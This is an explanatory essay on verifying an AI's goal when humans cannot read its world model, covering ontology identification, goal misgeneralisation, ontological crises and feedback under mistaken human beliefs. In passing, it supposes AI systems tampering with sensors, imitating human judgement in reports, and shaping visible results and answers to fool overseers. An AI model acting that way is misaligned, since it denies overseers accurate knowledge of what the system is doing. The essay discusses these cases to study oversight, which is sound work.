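# Verifying that an AI pursues its intended goal when humans cannot follow its model of the world

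## What it means to verify an AI's goal

Verifying an AI's goal means getting strong enough evidence to justify believing that the AI is pursuing or achieving what people want from it. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It is especially hard when an AI has learned to describe the world in terms that people don't recognise, because people can only state the goal in their own terms.

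### Diamond without atoms

Suppose that people ask an AI to make as much diamond as it can, and define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about alignment. The article uses diamond because its definition looks crisp, unlike those of happiness or fairness. Now suppose that the AI learns to model the world without atoms as basic objects. It predicts very well what furnaces and gases will do, but nothing inside it is labelled "carbon", and nobody can say which pattern of numbers, if any, represents a carbon atom bonded to four others. The people who gave the AI its goal must still judge whether it is making diamond.

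These people are the AI's *overseers*. The AI's *world model* is the part of it that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from the AI's own actions. Engineers may have written this model explicitly, or it may exist only implicitly in the weights of a trained network. An *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations that a world model, human or artificial, uses to describe the world. The overseers' ontology contains atoms and bonds, while the AI's contains something else, perhaps states of a quantum field or regularities that physicists have never named. The *intended goal* is what the overseers want achieved, stated in their own ontology.

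Overseers need to specify that goal before they look at the results. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that if they reconstruct their intention afterwards, they can describe almost any harmful consequence as unintended. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. The invention might have fitted everything its users wanted and knew at the time. But if transformers turned out to do severe harm, someone who judged the AI only by consequences could call it misaligned decades later.

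A *latent variable* is a fact about the world that a given observer cannot see directly and must infer. For someone looking at a gemstone, the bonds between its atoms are latent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) stresses that whether a variable is latent depends on the observer, since one party may observe what another has to guess. Even with the same data, one party may be able to infer more than another. In one of the paper's examples, a drone streams its camera and laser range-finder data to a human operator. The operator and the drone's AI receive the same measurements, but the operator cannot interpret the laser data, so the AI may have much better estimates of the size and distance of the objects around the drone.

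A learned model is *opaque* when humans can copy it and run it but cannot read its contents as statements about the world. Arbital distinguishes opacity from ignorance of physics. The overseers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of (an unknown substrate), or they may know what diamond is but be unable to find it inside the AI's model (an unknown representation).

A readable model does not remove the difficulty by itself. Arbital describes an imaginary AI whose programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They allow it to consider only universes built from classical atoms. In its model, carbon is object type 6, and every atom carries a list of the atoms bonded to it. The AI's goal is to maximise the amount of diamond, defined as the number of type-6 objects whose list holds exactly four other type-6 objects. The programmers can read all of this, and the count is right in any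 future the AI considers. But the real world is quantum-mechanical, so none of the permitted hypotheses describes it directly. The simplest one that fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's sensors. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond in that outer universe, which does not exist, and it is unclear what it would do in the real one.

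The story is deliberately unrealistic. A more ordinary version would probably happen sooner, because an AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovers new physics. Translating a goal from one ontology to another is a separate formal problem, and parts of it require judgement as well as mathematics. For example, an AI that has just learned about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon when making diamond.

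### Four claims about the AI

Four claims about such a system are easy to confuse: that it is achieving the intended goal now, that it is trying to, that it will go on doing so in new situations, and that someone is justified in believing any of these. Another gemstone, moissanite, helps to separate them. It is silicon carbide, in which each carbon atom bonds to four silicon atoms, so it doesn't meet the overseers' definition of diamond. But it looks much like diamond and often passes the thermal probe tests jewellers use to screen stones.

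An AI might run a factory that grows crystals from methane and, because of its training, choose whatever actions it predicts will yield stones that pass the probe. Since methane contains no silicon, the stones that pass are diamonds. This AI would achieve the intended goal without trying to. An AI tries to make diamond if it selects actions because its world model predicts that they will lead to diamond. Trying in this sense does not imply feelings or consciousness. An AI can also try to make diamond and fail, for example by misjudging a furnace's temperature and producing graphite.

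Whether an AI succeeds or fails does not show what it is trying to do. Cold Takes' *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* argues that deep learning models could have many different motivations that all lead to good performance on a task. Großmann notes that an aligned system may cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and that a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

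Then a supplier delivers gas that contains silicon, and the AI begins to grow large amounts of moissanite. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, the AI performs optimally by the training objective in all the situations it was trained on, but in the new situations it performs optimally by some other objective and very badly by the original one. The definition excludes an AI that breaks down when conditions change, such as one that stops making stones altogether. Even a long record of success therefore supports a prediction about what the AI will do with new gas only if the overseers have some reason to think that its target was diamond and not the reading on the probe.

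Unlike the other claims, the claim about justification concerns the overseers and their evidence. An AI could be making diamond, be trying to make it, and be certain to continue, while its overseers had only a hunch that this was so. Overseers can also have good evidence for a belief that turns out to be false. The essay *Reasons not to trust AI* distinguishes an AI's alignment from its overseers' assurance of that alignment, and treats the alien character of AI systems as an obstacle to assurance in particular. An overseer deciding whether to leave the factory running overnight needs assurance, because the AI's alignment cannot guide the decision unless the overseer has grounds to believe in it.

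### Why verification comes in degrees

Proof is the strongest kind of verification, but there are weaker kinds, and they can be measured. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a sort of driving test for robots, short enough to be practical and valid for any robot that takes it. They score states of the world with a reward function that stands for the human's values. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward that any policy could collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted, and let V^π(s) be the total that the robot's policy π would collect. The robot is ε-aligned if

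V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

The tolerance ε limits how far the robot may fall short of the best possible conduct. If the robot falls short by more than ε in at least one state, the test may pass it with probability at most δ_fpr, the permitted rate of false passes. If the robot stays within ε in every state, the test may fail it with probability at most δ_fnr. Verification is exact when ε and δ_fpr are both zero. Allowing either to be larger gives weaker but still useful assurance.

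Brown and colleagues prove that a human can verify a robot's goal exactly with a short test if the robot answers questions about its reward function, the value it assigns to states and actions, or which of two courses of events it prefers. Exact verification is impossible if the human can only ask what the robot would do. The proof assumes that the robot acts rationally on some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of the same features of the world that the human uses. For the diamond AI, most of the difficulty is in satisfying the assumption of shared features. "Number of carbon atoms bonded to four others" would have to be a quantity in the AI's own model, and the overseers would have to know which one.

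*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a stricter definition. A hypothesis about an AI's alignment is verifiable under a given set of tests only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same distribution of test results. The hypotheses "it aims at diamond" and "it aims at stones that pass the probe" predict the same results for a factory supplied with pure methane, so those tests can verify neither. Santos-Grueiro concludes that compliance in tests is necessary but insufficient evidence of alignment.

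This is a good account of what tests can do alone, but it sets the bar for justified belief too high. When two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds exactly where they stood:

P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) = P(A) / P(B), if P(evidence | A) = P(evidence | B).

A and B need not have been equally likely at the start. Someone with independent reasons to think B far-fetched may reasonably believe A, just as people believe that bread will nourish them tomorrow even though many other hypotheses fit every meal so far. For an AI's goals, it matters whether overseers have such reasons and how good those reasons are.

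The amount of evidence needed also depends on what the AI is built to do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that alien motivations are a real problem in systems that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can, where even a minor flaw may matter a great deal. The essay focuses instead on building an AI that follows instructions safely, and argues that this would probably leave much more room for error. On that view, the standard of verification should rise with the power and independence people give the AI.

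### The argument against justified belief

Several authors have supplied parts of an argument that overseers could have no justification at all. This is a reconstruction of that argument.

1. A human's belief that the AI is achieving the intended goal must rest on observed outcomes, on inspection of the AI, or on the AI's own reports.
2. Visible outcomes do not settle the matter when the goal concerns things that the human cannot see or recognise.
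3. Inspection does not settle it if the goal's objects lie in a learned model that nobody can read.
4. Reports do not settle it if the AI learned to give them by matching human judgement.
5. So where outcomes, inspection and reports all fail, the belief is unjustified.

The list of sources in premise 1 may be incomplete. Overseers usually know something about what data the AI learned from, which behaviour its training rewarded, and how similar systems have turned out. They may also have theoretical reasons to expect any good predictor of our world to develop something like the concept of a carbon atom. Stretching "inspection" to cover all of this makes premise 3 much harder to defend, because overseers may be able to understand an AI's training history even if they cannot understand its model of the world.

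Premise 2 draws on the fact that people care about much more than they can see. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that learns what someone wants by having them rank pictures of possible worlds. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country that the pictures don't happen to show, so the person ranks it level with a world that has no genocide, despite caring a great deal about the difference. The usual reply is that better instruments may later reveal what is hidden now. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846, an example Friedl and colleagues use, and a laboratory can tell moissanite from diamond where a jeweller's probe cannot. But an AI, unlike Neptune, might be able to interfere with the instruments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider an AI that guards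 a diamond in a vault and could tamper with the cameras, and they doubt that adding sensors would keep working against a sufficiently sophisticated system.

The clearest support for premise 3 is Arbital's discussion of an idealised agent whose world model can be any computer program that predicts its sensory input. No general rule translates an arbitrary program of that kind into statements about carbon atoms, even if the program models the world accurately down to the atom. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a more extreme case, in which human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. The essay presents this as an assumption, which a reader can reject. Trained networks are not arbitrary programs, and people can read more of them as tools improve. A commenter on the Arbital article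 calls the whole difficulty an artefact of the diamond example, which tempts people to write the goal into the AI's model by hand. The commenter argues that whatever process first taught the AI what a word refers to could teach it again after its model of physics changed. That may well be a better way to give an AI a goal, but overseers would still need a way to check that the process worked.

A theorem supports premise 4. Where humans can check the answers, an AI that reports what its world model represents and an AI that reports what a human would conclude will give the same answers and earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the human-imitating kind even if the feedback never contains a mistake, provided that the evaluator would err in some situation outside training. The result covers training methods that depend only on behaviour and are indifferent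 between equally capable systems, so it does not apply to a method that also examines the AI's internals. It shows that the training it covers may go wrong, but not that it will. The theorem also assumes that human and AI describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be when the AI's model has nothing corresponding to the question.

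The conclusion depends on what "settle" means. According to premises 2 to 4, each source of evidence leaves the matter open when taken alone. Each may still have some value, and a laboratory analysis, a partial reading of the network and a consistent set of answers might together make a belief about the AI's goal reasonable. Combining them would help less if one fault could corrupt them all. For example, an AI that models its overseers well could shape both the visible results and its answers to match what they expect.

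People also trust one another even though they cannot read each other's brains, which suggests that opacity alone does not rule out justified trust. *Reasons not to trust AI* argues that this trust rests on a shared evolutionary history, which lets us infer a good deal about people from their behaviour. We have no such history with AI systems, and developers train them to act human and appear trustworthy, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence in an AI than in a person.

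## Translating a goal between two models of the world

A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. It is defined only for states described in the terms of a particular model. If an AI adopts a better model that uses different terms, the old function may not apply to any state in the new one.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an AI that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates temperature from the movement of atoms. Then quantum physics replaces classical physics in the AI's model. Atoms are not basic objects in the new model and may not appear in it at all, so the function no longer has the inputs it needs. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The AI cannot plan until it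 has some rule for deciding which states in the new model count as having the right temperature.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over sensor readings, because a thermometer gives the same number whatever theory explains it. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want the AI to change its environment. Sensor readings are only a proxy for that change, and the AI may be able to manipulate them.

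A crisis does not necessarily stop the AI from acting. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes programmers who train a system to produce diamond. They label the training data by how much diamond each outcome contains, and write a tool that finds atoms in the system's first model of physics. Later the system develops a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon anywhere in it, so every outcome gets the same score, c. Let p be the probability that the system gives to nuclear physics. The expected utility of an action a is then

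EU(a) = p·c + (1 − p)·E[U | a, atoms are basic].

The term p·c is the same for every action, so even if p is 0.999999, the system's choices depend entirely on the one-in-a-million chance that indivisible carbon atoms exist. Arbital points out that such a system behaves exactly like an AI that cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon. Overseers might see a system that plans competently and never breaks down, even though its goal no longer has anything to do with the diamonds in front of them.

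### De Blanc's method

De Blanc keeps the old utility function and translates states of the new model into states of the old one. This requires an *ontology map*, a function φ that takes each new state to the old state that best describes it. The AI rates a new state by looking up the utility of its translation. The map may also spread one new state over several old states, in which case the rating is a weighted average of their utilities.

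The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states, and both models must share the same actions and sensor readings.

1. Write each model as tables of probabilities. The table T^x gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes action x. The table A gives the chance of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.
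2. Choose a trial map φ from new states to old ones, and another, φ⁻¹, from old to new. Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse.
3. Test whether each model can stand in for the other. Translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The outcome, φ⁻¹T₀^xφ, should be close to the new model's own prediction, T₁^x. The same should hold in the other direction.
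4. Test whether the translated states lead to the same sensor readings, so that A₀φ is close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ is close to A₀.
5. Add up the discrepancies and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.

De Blanc measures each discrepancy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which indicates how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Following his verbal description, the quantity to minimise is

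Σₓ D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

In his worked example, an agent believes that it is standing in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four locations have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a program that started from random maps and kept making small improvements. The program settled on several different answers, and this was the best map from ten runs:

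| Location in the new model | Location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent should still go to the right end. The program worked out which ends matched from how the agent moves and what it sees, without being told.

The middle location has no such clear match. If the goal had been to stand at the old location 2, the new utilities would have been 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The 0.503 is a compromise from matching five locations to four, not a sign that the agent is unsure where it is standing. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. That is true of the ends of the corridor, but the middle of the five locations comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276.

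De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also scores a map only by movements and sensor readings, which may leave out what people care about. For example, both models might include a stone sealed in a vault, which may be diamond or moissanite. If no action can change the stone and no sensor can identify it, a map that swaps diamond and moissanite scores as well as the correct one but reverses the overseers' preference. A richer model, in which diamond and moissanite eventually have different effects, would give the two maps different scores.

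The method also needs a complete table of the new model's states, which an opaque network does not provide. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding the correct map when the AI's model was learned rather than designed. One approach is to train a component that uses the AI's internal state to answer human questions.

### Three ways to plan

The same kind of map can connect a person's model to an AI's. Let U_H be the person's utility function over histories of the world, described in the human ontology. Let w be a history described in the AI's ontology. If φ translates w into a probability distribution over human histories, the AI can rate w by

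U_AI(w) = E[U_H(φ(w))].

For example, the map might give a 90% probability that w is a history with 10 kilograms of diamond and a 10% probability that w is a history with none. If the person values each kilogram equally, w is worth 9 kilograms.

Suppose the AI has somehow learned the person's ontology and utility function. It could use them to plan in three ways, each with a drawback.

With **imitation**, the AI does what the person would do. This needs no map between the two models, but it gives up the AI's better predictions and its ability to find plans the person would never think of. In the crystal factory, the AI would run the furnace much as its overseers would.

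The AI can search in the human's model, looking for the plan which that model predicts will turn out best. This gives up the AI's better predictions but keeps its skill at search. It works well for a logic puzzle, where a person can recognise a solution without being able to find one, but badly where the person's model is wrong. For example, if the overseers don't know that their new gas contains silicon, the AI might choose a furnace schedule that would make excellent diamond from pure methane but makes moissanite from the new gas.

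**Search in the AI's model.** The AI predicts the results of each plan with its own model and rates them with U_AI. This uses all of the AI's abilities and would take account of the silicon, but it doesn't protect against a faulty map. If φ translates silicon carbide as diamond, better predictions only help the AI make more silicon carbide.

People act on their own picture of the world, so an AI that infers what they want from their behaviour needs to model that picture, the human ontology. Many methods for learning values implicitly skip this step and infer what the person wants in the AI's terms, because they don't distinguish between the two ontologies. If someone miscalculates because they don't know quantum physics, an AI that assumes they share its model must either conclude that they wanted the bad result or explain the mistake. To explain such mistakes in general, it would need the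 human ontology.

Searching in the AI's model requires an exceptionally good map. It has to cover any future that the AI's plans might bring about, including those with technology no human has imagined. *The Pointers Problem* notes that the idea of genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model of the world. The map also has to capture subtle human concepts. For instance, if a plan involves manipulating people, φ should translate its results into a history in which those people have little autonomy, even if they seem content.

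### How search exploits a faulty map

A map that is nearly always right can still be dangerous, because a search for the highest-rated plan favors plans that the map overrates. Suppose a map is wrong about one plan in every ten thousand, and each error rates a worthless plan above all the good ones. A plan picked at random has a 0.01% chance of being one of these worthless plans. An AI that compares N random plans and carries out the highest-rated one will choose a worthless plan if the N plans include at least one such error, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9999^N.

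The table gives this probability for several values of N. The last column covers a milder case, in which only one error in a hundred makes a plan look better than it is and the rest make plans look worse.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a worthless plan if every error overrates | Chance if one error in a hundred overrates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
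| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

Overseers who spot-checked a thousand random plans would have a 90% chance of finding no errors. They might then approve a map that fails in almost every search over a million plans. A better test would examine the plans that the search selects.

The result depends on what kind of errors the map makes. If it gave some plans random ratings from the same range as the correct ones, the top-rated plan would be no more likely than any other to be misrated. A sequel to *The Pointers Problem* invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable when someone optimises it, and concludes that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. That seems too strong as a general rule, because an approximation can be good enough if it never greatly overrates a bad plan. However, this is much harder to establish than a low average error rate.

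There is reason to expect that some outcomes will be badly overrated. Soares discusses a proposal to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices, and then have an AI produce as many of them as possible. In ordinary life, almost everything that looks and sounds like a happy person is one. But the easiest way to produce a very large number is to build small machines that imitate happiness. The recogniser misclassifies these machines because it was never trained on them, and the AI's search selects them because they score so highly.

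Searches have also exploited unforeseen possibilities in practice. Soares cites an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to develop an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, the algorithm used the tracks of a circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. In a simulation limited to the features people considered relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator.

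Searching for plans in the human's model has a similar weakness, since it can find plans that look good only because the person's beliefs are mistaken. Imitation is less prone to this problem because the AI doesn't look for extreme plans.

Overseers can try to catch a bad plan by previewing its results in their own terms, but both ways of doing this can miss problems. They can run the plan through the human model, which does not involve φ but leaves out anything that the human model doesn't contain, such as silicon in the gas. Or the AI can predict the results with its own model and use φ to translate them. This preview includes the AI's extra knowledge, but it relies on the same map that the search may have exploited, so if φ translates moissanite as diamond, the preview will show diamond.

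A second map could help if its mistakes were independent of the first map's. If each map were wrong about one plan in ten thousand, both would be wrong about the same plan only once in a hundred million. A search over a million plans that required both maps to approve would then have about a 1% chance of encountering a plan that both got wrong. But two maps trained on the same data, with the same gaps, would probably share many more mistakes.

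### Concepts that do not translate cleanly

The examples so far assume that a correct translation exists. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontology identification is a collection of problems, some much harder than others. The easiest have *bridge laws*, statements that link a term in one theory to a term in another. Soares's diamond case has one, because the system could equate carbon atoms with nuclei that contain six protons. Pain is harder to translate, since different brains may realise it through different physical states, and the translation would have to cover all of them.

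Some concepts in one model have no counterpart in the other. Suppose a woman wants above all to protect people's souls, and the AI's model contains nothing like a soul. If the map translates every future as one without souls, the AI becomes indifferent between them, like Soares's system. If the map uses the nearest match instead, that might be a person's memories or character, and she may or may not accept the substitute. In one of Pärnpuu's cases, someone who has no sister gives a system the goal of finding his sister. The nearest match, perhaps a cousin, would clearly be wrong. Another case is a devout Christian who loses her faith. She may give up some of the goals she based on it and keep others, such as helping the poor, for new reasons. Her old model of the world does not determine which goals she keeps.

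A concept may also be missing from the AI's model because the AI had no use for it. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* suggests that human values appear only at a level of description more abstract than biology but less abstract than population statistics. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would push an AI towards a more detailed level, where it might predict everything a person does without representing what the person values.

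Other concepts split in two when a model of the world becomes more detailed. People once had little need to ask which parts of a mind make someone a person. A fuller account of minds raises the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the relevant parts and lack others. Arbital compares this to deciding whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. An AI could know every physical fact about a chimpanzee and still not know how much to care about it.

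The formula for U_AI can make such decisions look like uncertainty about facts. Suppose that φ gives a 50% probability that a chimpanzee is a person. The formula then gives the chimpanzee half of a person's value, just as it would if there were an unknown fact and the odds were even. But there may be no fact to discover, in which case the 50% is a judgement about how much chimpanzees matter.

Sometimes the concept was confused from the start, as when people thought heat was a basic substance or quality. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that someone who values warmth and learns that heat is only moving particles should attach the value to the moving particles rather than despair. This is persuasive for warmth, because it still provides almost everything people wanted from it. The right approach to souls is less clear. Some people would say that they had always cared about minds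 and had misdescribed them, while others would say that what they cared about does not exist.

In these cases overseers cannot verify the map just by comparing it with the facts. They also have to decide what they want the concept to cover. An AI could ask them, as Arbital suggests, but it would first have to find them in its new model, and its concept of an overseer might have changed too.

The role of judgement also makes it puzzling how an AI could learn the map from examples. Suppose people train an AI on a finite set of plain factual questions, and this is enough for it to find the correct map. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the question of where the AI would have got the necessary information about human values if the training data deliberately contained none. Factual categories may already reflect human interests, or the map may work for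 plain facts and fail on cases that require judgement.

### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* gives a general explanation of why goals are hard to move between models. It represents a person as an ideal reasoner who has a causal model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)]. Most of the variables in X are latent. People's eyes receive light, but people value things they infer from it, such as trees and other people. As the example of the hidden genocide showed, they care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates.

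*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) represents a value as an outcome paired with a number that measures how the person would judge the outcome if they encountered it. A person can therefore value a variable they have never thought about. Behaviour reveals such values poorly. If nothing a woman does could affect a distant stranger's happiness, we cannot infer from her choices how much she cares about it.

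The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Some variables may correspond to nothing. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy, and not merely want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy this wish. An AI that uses the person's model to choose its actions may predict the world badly, but a better model may have no variable to which the person's wishes apply.

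Many human concepts, such as the essay's example of "tree", are easier to translate than "ghost". Trees resemble one another in so many ways that examining one helps to predict others, and even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern. If it did, a map between the two models could match the human concept to the alien's. How many human concepts are like this is partly an empirical question.

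One commenter on the essay argues that nobody should impose a general rule of translation from outside, because people have preferences about how their own values are reinterpreted. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, a person who doesn't trust that belief has good reason to reject the AI's plans, even if the AI has learned their values perfectly. The commenter therefore wants an AI to learn both what people want and how they would, on reflection, want to form and revise their beliefs. This handles the ghost case better than a rule that always picks the nearest match, but it leaves overseers with more to verify, because people's reflective standards are harder to observe than their choices.

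### Whether to work on translation at all

Some alignment researchers doubt that ontology identification is the right part of the problem to study. They see a more basic difficulty in separating what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Nobody has a credible general method for doing this, even given unlimited computing power and complete data about human behaviour. Any method that succeeded would have to account for mistakes caused by a wrong picture of the world, so it would deal with ontology along the way. Solving ontology identification first would not help much with the other kinds of mistake. These researchers also argue that the known ways of avoiding the basic difficulty, such as having an AI imitate people or do what they would approve of, define everything in terms of human behaviour and do not need a map between the two models of the world either.

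Researchers who favour working on translation accept much of this argument, but reply that even a limited solution would be useful for AI systems with concrete physical tasks, such as making diamond, which do not need a full account of human values. They also see few promising ways to attack the more basic difficulty directly, so they prefer a smaller problem where they might make progress. The sceptics would rather study when any learned judgement carries over from familiar situations to very different ones, since a successful translation would also have to carry over in this way.

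The case for studying translation is stronger for verification than this exchange suggests, because overseers who build an AI without a map between its model and theirs may still need one to find out what the AI is doing. One compromise would use the AI's predictions without its internal representation. The AI would forecast what people will observe if it carries out a plan, and people would interpret those observations using their own model. That would account for some facts the overseers don't know, such as that a probe reading will change. But if a plan would produce moissanite that passes every test the overseers intend to run, the forecast would look the same as one for diamond.

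## Judging the AI by its observed outcomes

Overseers may not need to translate the AI's model if they can judge the AI by its results. If the stones that leave the crystal factory are diamonds, it may not matter how the AI's model represents them. People already trust many things this way. Patients accept a general anaesthetic without knowing how it works, because nearly everyone who has one wakes up, and drivers trust engines they have never looked inside.

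This kind of trust is often reasonable, but it depends on conditions that are easy to overlook because doctors and engines usually meet them. The overseers must be able to see the result and tell whether it is good in time to respond. They must also see many such results. The AI must not have made the result look good by influencing the overseers or altering their instruments.

### When results are good evidence

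Cars only partly meet the first condition. A driver notices whether the engine starts and how fast the car accelerates, but not how much nitrogen oxide leaves the exhaust. Years of trouble-free driving are good evidence that the engine is reliable, but almost no evidence about its emissions.

A result can also be fully visible and still hard to judge. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. The reader can see every line but may lack the competence to tell whether the proof is correct. People in this position tend to use other signs of quality instead. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating language model output relied heavily on its length, formality and number of citations, all of which can mask factual errors.

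Harm may appear long after the decision that caused it. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of these women's daughters, who were in their teens and early twenties. A doctor who judged the drug by the health of mothers and newborn babies would have had no warning of the cancer.

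Repeated trials help only if there is something to compare the results with. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, and many of the patients recovered, as they would have anyway. Even with a fair comparison, ruling out rare faults takes many trials. If a fraction p of an AI's jobs are bad, the chance that n thorough audits of random jobs find nothing wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. Overseers therefore need about 3,000 clean audits to be fairly sure that fewer than one job in a thousand is bad. If auditors catch only 40% of bad jobs, overseers need about 7,500. This calculation assumes that later jobs will resemble the audited ones, and it concerns the quality of the AI's work, not its goal.

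As for the last condition, a doctor could make a patient with a broken ankle feel better by prescribing a painkiller, but the patient might then walk on the ankle and damage it further. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. The readings were accurate but did not reflect what the cars emitted on the road.

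Patients trust doctors, and drivers trust engines, partly because of other people's inspection and not only because of the results they see. Medical schools, licensing boards and other doctors examine what a doctor does, and engineers know how an engine works even if drivers don't. When nobody can read an AI's model of the world, that support is much weaker, so trust in the AI has to depend more on its results.

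### What feedback reveals about people's values

Developers commonly train AI systems on people's ratings of their behaviour. If people rate what they believe happened and not what did happen, the ratings may teach the AI the wrong goal. Lang and Forré analyse when an AI's designers could still work out what people want. Their model has four parts:

1. People judge a course of events, ξ, by a finite list of features, such as how much diamond a factory produces. The true strength of feature i in ξ is λᵢ(ξ).
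2. Each feature has a value to the person, Rᵢ, which may be negative. The true value of the course of events is G(ξ) = Σᵢ λᵢ(ξ)·Rᵢ.
3. The person receives an observation, o, such as a video or a weekly report, and forms a belief about how strongly each feature is present, εᵢ(o).
4. The person's feedback is a weighted sum of these beliefs, F(o) = Σᵢ εᵢ(o)·Rᵢ.

The designers know the features, the true strengths and the beliefs, but none of the values Rᵢ. They want to recover G from the feedback.

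Suppose the overseers of the crystal factory care about two features: kilograms of diamond, which they can see, and tonnes of solvent leaking into the groundwater, which they can't see and never suspect. A kilogram of diamond is worth 1 to them and a tonne of leaked solvent is worth −4.

| Week | Diamond (kg) | Actual leak (tonnes) | Believed leak (tonnes) | Feedback | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
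| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 | −4 |

The overseers give the highest rating to the week that was worst for them. Because they always believe the leak is zero, the value of a leak is multiplied by zero and has no effect on their feedback. The true value of −4 fits all three ratings, but so do 0 and +100. An AI that settled on +100 would try to leak solvent, and the feedback would not penalize it.

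Lang and Forré call the remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It is the set of all possible differences between the true evaluation G and the other evaluations that fit the feedback equally well. To find it, take every change N to the values that would leave all the feedback the same, and work out what that change would do to the value of real events:

Ambiguity = { Σᵢ λᵢ(ξ)·Nᵢ , for every N such that Σᵢ εᵢ(o)·Nᵢ = 0 for all observations o }.

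In the factory, N can be any change to the value of a leak, so the ambiguity is the set of all multiples of the amount leaked.

A belief model is *complete* when the ambiguity is zero, so that only one evaluation of events fits the feedback. This is guaranteed if the true features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of feature combinations the person has believed in at some point. If we write each combination as (diamond, leak), the overseers have believed in (2, 0), (5, 0) and (8, 0). No weighted sum of these gives (5, 1), which is what happened in the second week.

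One more observation is enough to fix this, even if the overseers are wrong about what happened. Suppose a fourth week yields 4 kilograms of diamond, and a false alarm makes the overseers believe that 2 tonnes of solvent have leaked. Their feedback is −4. Since the designers know what the overseers believed, they can solve 4 + 2R = −4 and find that R, the value of each leaked tonne, is −4. The second week is now a weighted sum of combinations the overseers believed had occurred, because (5, 1) = ½(4, 2) + 1½(2, 0). Lang and Forré give a similar example, in which an evaluator overlooks a security hole in one program but believes that another program has one. Background knowledge can also remove the ambiguity, such as when the designers already know how much people dislike one feature relative to another.

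Ignoring the overseers' beliefs would be worse than leaving the matter open. If the designers assumed that the overseers knew about the leaks, they would match the feedback of 2, 5 and 8 to the actual leaks of 0, 1 and 3, and conclude that a leak has a value of exactly zero. That value would fit the feedback perfectly, so they would have no reason to doubt it.

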